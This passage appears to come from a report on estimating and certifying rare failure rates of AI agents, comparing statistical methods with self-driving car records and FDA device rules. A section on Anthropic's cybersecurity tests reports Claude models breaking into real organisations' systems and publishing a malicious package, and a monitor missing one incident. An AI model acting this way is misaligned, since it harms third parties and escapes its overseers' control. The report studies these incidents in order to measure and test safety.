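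The researchers compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each a particular model on a particular prompt. For 37 of them, the estimate was within a factor of three of the count, and the rarest rates were a few in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 graded answers, plus typically 1,000 to 3,000 ungraded ones for the scan, which is far fewer than direct counting needs.

Errors in individual estimates matter more to a certifier than average accuracy. When asked to write a function that reads a file safely, one fine-tuned version of the model failed 8 times in 100,000, but ALE's estimate was about 1 in 100,000. Its 95% interval did not include the directly counted rate.

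The researchers' description of the failures suggests why. The fine-tuning had taught the model to use a secure loading function, and all 8 failures used it but failed the benchmark's security test because they didn't handle one type of error. Reversing the fine-tuning mostly brings back the insecure function, so it amplifies a different failure from the one that remained. This could easily happen with other safety training, because the failures that remain afterward are often ones the training did not address. If the payment company trained its agent to check bank details, reversing that training would reveal little about how often the agent pays an invoice twice.

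ALE also produces an importance sampling estimate from the same batch as a cross-check. On short expressions, where the failure takes only one form, this estimate was about as accurate as extrapolation. On longer functions, it was sometimes far worse. In one case, none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, while extrapolation was 31% too high. An auditor would not know which of these situations applied, because finding out requires the direct count that ALE is meant to replace.

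ALE gives no estimate if more than half the answers in the graded batch fail. This rule is sensible but untested, because the researchers added it after seeing the direct count for a case in which ALE would have overestimated one rate by a factor of 71. In a separate run with stricter rules for choosing α, ALE gave estimates within a factor of three for 30 of 35 targets and no estimate for the other five.

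ALE requires access to the model from before and after fine-tuning, including the full token probabilities of both versions. A developer has this access, but the payment company would not if it rented its model from another firm. ALE also can't directly evaluate an approval check that runs outside the agent, because installing the check doesn't change the model's probabilities. At most, ALE could help estimate how often the agent attempts a dangerous payment. The engineers would still have to measure how many of those attempts the check misses.

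### Guaranteed bounds

None of these estimates comes with an upper bound like the one from the rule of three, which holds however the failures are distributed. Three other methods offer mathematical guarantees, but they guarantee different things.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. The program explores the tree of possible answers token by token, giving priority to branches that look harmful. It adds the exact probability of each harmful answer it finds to a running total. The true probability can't be lower than this total, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

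In one experiment, a small Llama model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. After generating about 1,000 tokens, the program had established that the harm rate was at least 6 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 4.9%. If the grader (here a list of forbidden words) is right, this lower bound refutes a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. But it can't show that the model is safe, because the only upper bound still comes from direct sampling.

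*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many answers a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. It uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A prompt "survives" if the testers reach their sampling limit before seeing an unsafe answer. The method trains a second model to predict when the first unsafe answer will come, then corrects its predictions using a separate set of prompts, so that for about 90% of new prompts the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than predicted.

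This guarantee doesn't require the predictions to be accurate or successive answers to be independent. However, it applies to prompts as a group, so 10% of them may produce an unsafe answer sooner than predicted, possibly on the first try. With limited data, the guarantee is also weaker than 90%. Suppose the testers use 10,000 prompts for the correction, and each prompt has only a one in ten chance of being sampled long enough to check its prediction. The paper's formula then gives a worst-case guarantee of about 65%. The method could help the payment company decide which requests need extra checks, but it doesn't show that the overall failure rate is low.

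A guaranteed upper bound is what a certifier usually wants, and Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for machines such as cars and drones. One of the researchers works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. The method first searches a simulator for the conditions in which the machine is likely to fail. It then draws part of the test from that region and the rest from ordinary conditions, and weights the results. If half the tests come from ordinary conditions, no result can have a weight above 2, which prevents a single failure from dominating the estimate. With N tests, the 95% upper bound is:

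weighted failure rate + √(7.4 × V/N) + 8.6 × W/(N − 1)

V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. In a simulation of one car braking behind another, this bound approached the true failure rate faster than the usual binomial bound as the number of tests grew.

However, the bound doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to certify extremely low rates. If 500 tests produce no failures and W is 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.4%, compared with 0.6% from 500 ordinary tests. A better formula could narrow that gap but not close it. If the search has missed a type of failure, only the 250 ordinary tests could find it, and 250 tests without a failure can't support a bound below 1.2%. An upper bound that holds no matter where the failures are therefore needs at least as many ordinary tests as the rule of three requires. To certify a lower rate with fewer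 tests, the testers have to assume something about where the failures are.

That assumption may be reasonable for the braking car, because a few numbers such as distance and speed describe its situation, and failures cluster near the edge of the safe range. It is much harder to defend for an agent that reads invoices and emails. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* adds that the guarantee depends on a realistic simulator and on the testers having the right distribution of ordinary conditions. DNV recommends stating these assumptions openly so others can challenge them.

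### What a certifier could use

The table compares what each method produces with the systems on which researchers have tested it.

| Method | Result | Tested on | Possible use in certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Estimate for one prompt | Single answers | Finding prompts that need more testing |
| Extreme-value forecast (Anthropic) | Forecast for the worst of many queries | Single answers and multiple-choice questions | Planning for a larger deployment |
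| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Estimate for one prompt | Short pieces of code, typically under 100 tokens | Comparing a model before and after safety training |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Guaranteed lower bound for one prompt | Answers of up to 128 tokens | Refuting a claim that a rate is very low |
| Time to first unsafe answer (Davidov and colleagues) | Guarantee for most prompts, not for each one | Toxic text | Setting limits on use |
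| Weighted testing (Dietrich and colleagues) | Guaranteed upper bound | Simulated cars and drones | Supporting a limit claim, if the simulator is realistic |

None of these tests involved a language model agent carrying out a long task. The closest evidence comes from *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, by Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, which examined two shortcuts for estimating how often agents complete difficult tasks. One splits the task into milestones and multiplies their probabilities, as in the test of the Gemini models described earlier. It underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks. The other uses help from a human expert to estimate what the agent could do alone, and it underestimated the success rate on every task. If the task is dangerous, these underestimates make the agent look safer than it is.

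Splitting is a more promising technique for long runs. Parulekar and Liu explain that it replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. If a failure requires passing five stages, and 1 in 10 of the runs that reach each stage gets past it, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but testers can measure each stage with a modest number of runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a version that regularly shifts the sampling budget to the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure. Because every token still comes from the original model, testers avoid the long product of ratios that makes importance sampling unstable.

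The payment company could try this by saving the state of its simulation whenever the agent opens a suspicious invoice, then running many continuations from that point. The engineers would need a good way to recognise partial runs that are heading for failure, or they would concentrate on the wrong ones. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning such a signal from data, and estimates how often a population of users with a given share of attackers would cause a violation. Its guarantee limits how far the running estimate can rise by chance, which protects against false alarms, but a certifier worries more about an estimate that is too low.

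For now, an estimate from any of these methods is more useful for showing that an agent fails too often than for showing that it is safe enough to launch. If ALE estimates a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the company's limit is 1 in 10,000, the engineers have a strong reason to delay the launch and look at the failures. If the estimate is 1 in 100,000, they still don't know whether ALE missed a type of failure.

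A certifier could reduce this doubt by asking the developer to test the method on failures of the same agent that are common enough to count directly. For example, if a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 20,000 direct runs would produce about 20 failures. If the method doesn't predict roughly that many, its estimate for a failure a hundred times rarer isn't trustworthy.

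## Evidence from systems in use

Real use can reveal failures that a simulation misses, because the situations come from actual customers and fraudsters. It also provides far more runs than most companies could afford to simulate. If the payment company signs up 1,000 small firms that each make 2,000 payments a year, its agent will make 2 million payments a year.

Operating records also have weaknesses that a good simulated trial avoids. They usually lack a control group, so if failures fall after the company installs its approval check, the cause may be that fraudsters moved on to other targets. Customers miss some failures and don't report others. The company will also keep changing the agent, so a year's record may cover several versions of it.

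### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

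*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to measure a very low failure rate by running a system until it fails. Its example system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

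Agents are much cheaper to copy than aircraft, and a simulation can run faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles only one input a day but testers can try ten a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. An agent that pays a few invoices a day is closer to this system than to an aircraft. But the speed comes from simulation, so the company would again have to show that its simulated invoices resemble real ones.

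Extrapolating from past bug fixes does not help much either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults causing frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

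Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple formula for what a clean record says about the future. If an observer has no prior knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failures during a time t₀, the probability of no failures during a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. By the same reasoning, the payment company's 500 clean runs give an even chance that the next 500 will be clean, but a 95% chance only that the next 26 will be. To get even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer must either see a billion failure-free hours first or start with a strong belief that the system is reliable, which would itself need evidence.

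One option is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection. The payment company could hold every large transfer for a day so that the customer can cancel it. Many severe failures would then be recoverable, and the company could justify a less demanding limit.

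### How far a self-driving car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the exact version of the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

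Most other questions take more miles to answer. Measuring a fatality rate of that size to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with 80% power, takes 11 billion miles. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

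These figures are based on a fixed, exactly known human fatality rate. But the rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car that matched human drivers when testing began might be worse than them by the end. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show that cars were safe enough before putting them on sale.

### Giving credit for prior knowledge

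RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it requires a complete prior, and few assessors can justify every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early version, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to self-driving cars.

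The assessor makes one main statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The method then searches all the priors that agree with the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. If the car has had no fatalities, that prior puts the remaining 10% on a rate just above the human one, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. After n clean miles, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then:

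θ / (1 − θ) × e^(n × (p − ε))

Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence, p is the human fatality rate and ε is the engineering goal. The table shows how many clean miles are needed for 95% confidence. The last column applies the formula to a payment company that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and had an engineering goal of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a fatality | Payments without a severe failure |
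|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5,190 |
| 50% | 273 million | 2,970 |
| 90% | 69 million | 755 |

If prior confidence in the car is 90%, reaching 95% takes only a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, because the driving only has to roughly double the odds, from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who started at 95% would need no driving at all. The safety case therefore depends mostly on the argument for the prior rather than on the road test.

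Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that argument on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify with conventional methods, and on the track record of similar systems. A coded rule that blocks payments to unapproved accounts could justify high confidence that an agent won't send money to a stranger, far more than training the model to be careful could.

The conservative method also requires many more miles after a fatality. To support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor needs 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 3.9 billion with the conservative method and 90% prior confidence. After a death, the method's worst-case prior is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

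This assumes that each mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, and that the car and its surroundings stay the same. The method never supports a limit below the engineering goal, however many miles the car drives without incident, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates.

### What Waymo's record shows

Self-driving cars have since driven far enough to settle some of these questions. Waymo's taxis, which run in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have had, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo leaves out motorways and adjusts the rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

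The counts in the table come from Waymo's published figures. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% (−85% to −77%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% (−99% to −85%) |
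| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% (−97% to −84%) |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | −48% (−58% to −36%) |
| Airbag deployed in a head-on crash | 13 | 9 | −31% (−68% to +31%) |

The reductions in injuries are far too large to be due to chance, and they have held up as the mileage grew. An earlier peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary of it gives reductions of 92% for pedestrian injuries and 96% for injury crashes at intersections. After 271.3 million miles, the figures are 93% and 96%.

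Head-on crashes are still too rare to judge, and so are serious injuries in some cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there. A fleet that had these crashes at the same rate as human drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge. At the national rate RAND used, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so up to three of its crashes in that category could have been fatal. Even with no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of the 275 million RAND requires, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways and every type of vehicle.

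The comparison with human drivers also has problems. US regulators estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor contact. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rate upward for crashes that cause any injury. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, but it doesn't count a crash in that category until it obtains the police report. It has counted only 3, and another 3 would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

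Outside researchers have found a similar benefit. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an analysis of insurance claims also found substantial reductions. Neither result extends to places where the cars don't drive. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

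The payment company would struggle to make this comparison. Police have recorded car crashes for decades, but small firms keep no public count of how often their bookkeepers pay the wrong person. Without that count, the company could measure its agent's failure rate in use and still not know whether the agent was safer than the people it replaced.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Counts of real-world harm by AI agents are much less informative so far. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

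Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

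Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 1 in 47,000. If incidents occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. This corresponds to a rate between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000. The interval covers only chance variation, and other uncertainties are much larger.

The denominator is the biggest of these. The three incidents spanned six runs, four of them against the same organisation, so counting runs instead of incidents would double the rate. Many of the 141,006 runs may have had no working connection, or a target that Claude could find inside the simulation, so the rate among runs like the ones that went wrong could be far higher than 1 in 47,000.

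In a later assessment, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It found four incidents in total, or 1 in 120 million. Both denominators are correct, but the rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, and neither is Claude's general failure rate.

Detection is another weakness. The first search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding 4 out of 4 is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of incidents, and a new incident might be harder to recognise than a known one.

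The setting was also very unusual. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack something, told them the internet was unavailable and switched off the safeguards that protect its released products. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The payment company therefore can't use the 1 in 47,000 figure to predict how its agent will handle invoices, even if the agent uses the same model.

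The outcome of a single incident can also mislead. One of the models, an internal research model, stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and Anthropic first cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. Anthropic later reran the model from points within the same transcript, and the model usually continued the attack.

Even so, the incidents revealed a gap in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. The company has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

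The incidents also gave Anthropic real cases for testing its safety mechanisms. Auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning.

### Releasing an agent in stages

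Some failures will appear only in use, so a developer can start with a small release and expand it as evidence builds up. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, along with regulations that include scheduled safety reviews and change as evidence comes in.

Suppose the payment company limits its agent to 3,000 real payments of at most $500 each and finds no severe failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.1%. If the true rate is that high, a second stage of 30,000 payments would produce about 30 failures and cost customers at most $15,000. Going straight to 2 million payments could produce 2,000 failures and cost up to $1 million.

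The company should still expect at least one failure in the second stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other knowledge would put the chance of no failures at only 9%. The engineers should therefore decide beforehand how many failures, and of what kind, would make them pause. They should also choose pilot customers at random if they can, because firms that volunteer may have tidier accounts than the rest.

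A staged release can also provide the missing control group. If the company has a new version of its check, it can randomly assign half its customers to the new version and leave the rest on the old one, so that both groups face the same fraudsters in the same months. If payments were independent, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 37,000 payments per group, which a company handling 2 million a year can collect within weeks. Payments by the same customer resemble one another, so the company would need more than 37,000 per group.

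### Monitoring after release

A monitoring system has to count successes as well as failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard this is with public records. It combines a public database of AI incidents with the distance that autonomous cars drove in California to get a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. But some of the incidents happened outside California, and the database includes near misses that a human driver would never report to the police. The paper therefore urges caution when comparing this rate with human crash rates. The payment company can avoid the mismatch by logging every payment, along with the version of the agent that made it and whether the check was running.

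Complaints will still miss failures that customers don't notice. To estimate how many, the company can have people audit a random sample of payments that nobody complained about. If they review 3,000 and find no severe failures, the rate of unreported severe failures is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. That allows up to about 2,000 a year among 2 million payments, so the company would need a larger audit to show that the rate is lower.

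There is no settled general method for gathering evidence from AI systems in use. NIST's AI 800-4 draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and challenges in monitoring AI after deployment. NIST has also published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI.

### Why updates weaken the record

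Operating experience is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it. Suppose the company has seen 10,000 clean payments spread equally over ten versions of its agent. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03% if the versions are equally safe, but 0.3% if only the latest version's 1,000 payments count.

Even an update that fixes a known failure can make the agent less safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm it could do. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

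Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of a car's safety record still counts after a software update. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million fatality-free miles that the conservative method requires at 90% prior confidence, and its maker then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor's 90% prior confidence applied only to the old version. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

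For the payment agent, that old record would be 755 clean payments. After an update, the agent would need about 200 more at 99% confidence and about 1,900 at 80%. Fixing a typo in the agent's instructions might justify 99%, but replacing the underlying language model would not. If a supplier changes the model without telling the company, the company won't know to start counting again. Medical device regulators can approve a plan for some updates in advance, which at least settles what evidence each change will need.

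If the company keeps the approval check separate from the agent and leaves it unchanged when the model changes, its record of how the check handles a given kind of payment stays relevant. A new model may still attempt dangerous payments that the old one didn't, so the engineers would have to run the new model in simulation to see whether the check catches those too.

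## What medical device regulators accept as proof

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated devices such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves under a dedicated law since 1976. Its reviewers face a similar problem to someone certifying an AI agent, because the worst failures are rare and manufacturers can seldom afford a trial large enough to rule them out. The reviewers still have to decide, so their rules are a natural model for judging agents.

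### Reasonable assurance

The legal standard is "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Section 860.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), which eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* still listed in July 2026, explains what this means. A device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and if it poses no unreasonable risk of injury. A heart valve that causes blood clots in 2% of patients a year can be safe in law, because patients with a failing valve may do much worse without it. A device is effective if it produces clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for.

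The FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence". The best kind is a well-controlled investigation, but the regulation also accepts partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories and significant experience with a device already on sale. The regulation sets no minimum number of patients. The evidence required depends on the device, its conditions of use, its warnings and how much experience people have with it. European law requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but doesn't make clear what is sufficient, according to *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025).

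US law partly makes up for the missing number by letting a manufacturer settle the evidence requirements in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, a company planning to apply for approval can ask the FDA for a meeting about what evidence it will need to show that its device works. Within 30 days of the meeting, the FDA must specify the type of evidence in writing, and it can change this later only if keeping to it could harm public health. The FDA must also consider the least burdensome suitable way of evaluating the device. The payment company could make a similar agreement with a large customer or an insurer, fixing the definition of a severe failure, the number of runs and the pass mark before the first run.

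Under the regulation, isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions can't show that a device is safe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable. The same rule would suit agents. One transcript of an agent paying a fraudster is a good reason to investigate, but one of it refusing shows very little. Kaur's likelihood ratios support this, because when failures are rare, a single failure changes the odds far more than a clean test does.

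### Three risk classes and three routes to market

The statute divides devices into three classes by how much control they need:

- Class I devices, such as stethoscopes, need only general controls, which include registration and good manufacturing practice.
- Class II devices, such as most CT scanners, also need special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries and surveillance after sale.
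- Class III devices support life, are important for preventing serious harm to health or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, and nobody has enough information to show that the other controls would make them safe.

The definition of Class III puts a potentially dangerous device under the strictest review when too little is known about its safety. If a regulator applied this rule to AI agents, a developer who did not know how often its payment agent failed would face the strictest review until it found out.

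FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes to market. Premarket approval, the most demanding, is for high-risk devices and requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently of any other product. De Novo review is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The 510(k) route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that do have an equivalent, called a predicate. The manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, and may not need a clinical trial to do so.

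A 510(k) clearance therefore compares a device with its predicate, so its value as evidence depends on the predicate. Suppose the payment company could replace its approval check with any new version that let through severe failures at a rate no more than 10% higher than the previous version's. After seven replacements, that rate could have almost doubled, although every version passed. Comparing each new version with the original check would prevent this.

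The FDA can bar bad predicates from further use, and has done so for 1,758 devices since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. It also reports that manufacturers recall fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year. That figure is reassuring about known defects, but a recall happens only after someone notices a problem.

### The heart-valve standard

Artificial heart valves have one of the clearest numerical standards. Grunkemeier (2023), a heart-surgery statistician whose method the standard uses, tells its history in *The Story of OPC*. At a workshop in 1993, the FDA proposed randomised trials for new valves, while the manufacturers' association proposed comparing each new valve with fixed "objective performance criteria" (OPC), the average complication rates of valves already in use. The FDA adopted the criteria in its 1994 guidance.

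Under the original rule, a manufacturer had to show that the true rate of each complication was less than twice the reference rate. The proposal behind the rule called its criteria "arbitrary". For a complication with a reference rate of 1.2% a year, the limit is 2.4%. A test with a 5% chance of passing a valve at the limit and an 80% chance of passing one at the reference rate requires 800 valve-years of data, where a valve-year is one valve in one patient for one year.

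The table shows how well different pass marks separate these two valves. The probabilities assume that complications occur independently at a constant rate.

| Result in 800 valve-years | Valve at the reference rate (1.2%) | Valve at the limit (2.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected complications | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Chance of 11 or fewer | 74% | 3.2% |
| Chance of 12 or fewer | 83% | 5.6% |
| Chance of 19 or fewer | 99.8% | 54% |

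A pass mark of 12 complications comes closest to the intended 5% limit and 80% power. Applying the 5% limit strictly would lower the pass mark to 11 and the power to 74%.

The same calculation works for other reference rates. The test needs enough valve-years to produce about 9.6 complications at the reference rate, so the number required is 9.6 divided by that rate. For a reference rate of 0.2% a year, that is 4,800 valve-years. With 800, a manufacturer could pass only if it saw no complications, and the chance of that is just 20% for a valve at the reference rate.

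The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the criteria in 2005 and later relaxed the test. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Cardiovascular Implants* (2022) adopts the current ISO version unchanged. It recommends the criteria for new valves based on established designs. It requires at least 150 patients per valve position, each intended to be followed for at least a year, and 800 patient-years for a valve used in one position. The observed complication rate only has to be numerically below twice the reference rate. At a reference rate of 1.2%, a valve with up to 19 complications in 800 patient-years would pass. A valve whose true rate was exactly twice the reference rate would pass 54% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass 18% of the time.

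According to the standard, 800 patient-years give 80% power for only two complications: blood clots that travel through the body and, in mechanical valves, major bleeding. Requiring statistical significance for the rarer complications would have meant failing many good valves or running much longer trials. The revision also made the limits stricter by lowering the reference rates, but a valve that meets the current criteria still has much weaker statistical support than one that passed the original test.

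Grunkemeier considers the criteria a success. Only one approved valve has left the market because of complications after surgery, and it did not have to meet the criteria because the FDA approved it as a modification of an earlier valve. A later analysis found that it would have failed them. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Grunkemeier is not a neutral judge, having developed the criteria.

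The criteria required decades of careful counting. Albert Starr, who implanted the first successful artificial heart valve in 1960, followed his patients for life, starting with the first. The later revision drew on about 247,000 years of follow-up from published studies and FDA files. Nobody has a comparable count of severe failures by payment agents.

### One valve judged by the standard

Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues applied the original rule to a new valve made from cow tissue in *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis* (2017). Surgeons at 36 sites implanted it in 686 patients, with no control group. The main analysis covered complications more than 30 days after surgery, over 405 valve-years, when the version of the standard then in force required 400.

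The table compares the observed rates with the limits. The upper bounds are exact one-sided 95% bounds, calculated from the number of events that each published rate implies.

| Complication | Observed rate per year | Upper bound | Limit (twice the reference rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot travelling through the body | 2.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Clot on the valve | 0% | 0.74% | 0.4% |
| Infection of the heart lining or valve | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
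| Any leak around the valve | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Major leak around the valve | 0% | 0.74% | 1.2% |
| Any bleeding | 3.7% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Major bleeding | 2.7% | 4.5% | 1.8% |

Klautz and colleagues concluded that the valve met every limit except those for bleeding. They suggested that blood thinners patients were taking for other reasons might have caused the bleeding. This is plausible, but a trial without a control group can't test it. If the researchers had randomly assigned some patients to an established valve, those patients would have taken similar drugs, and the comparison would have shown whether the new valve caused extra bleeding.

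The result for clots on the valve is also weaker than it looks. Klautz and colleagues count the 0.4% limit as met because they saw no clots, but by the rule of three, 405 valve-years without a clot are only enough to show a rate below 0.74%. Showing a rate below 0.4% would take about 750 valve-years without a clot. They probably used the textbook formula, which gives a confidence interval of zero width when there are no events.

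The newer numerical rule has the opposite problem with rare complications. *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* covers 903 patients and 839 patient-years across two valve positions. All the major complication rates were below twice the reference rate except the rate of clots on aortic valves, which was above that limit because of a single case. When one event is enough to exceed the limit, the result depends almost entirely on luck. The same is true for an agent developer who sets a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 runs but tests only 500, because a single failure would exceed the limit.

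### What a drug trial can rule out

Drug regulators do recommend how many patients to study. ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, covers drugs that people take for a long time for conditions that are not life-threatening. The last column applies the rule of three to the guideline's numbers.

| Length of treatment | Patients | Upper bound if none has a given reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Any | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
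| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1% to 0.5% |
| One year | 100 | 3% |

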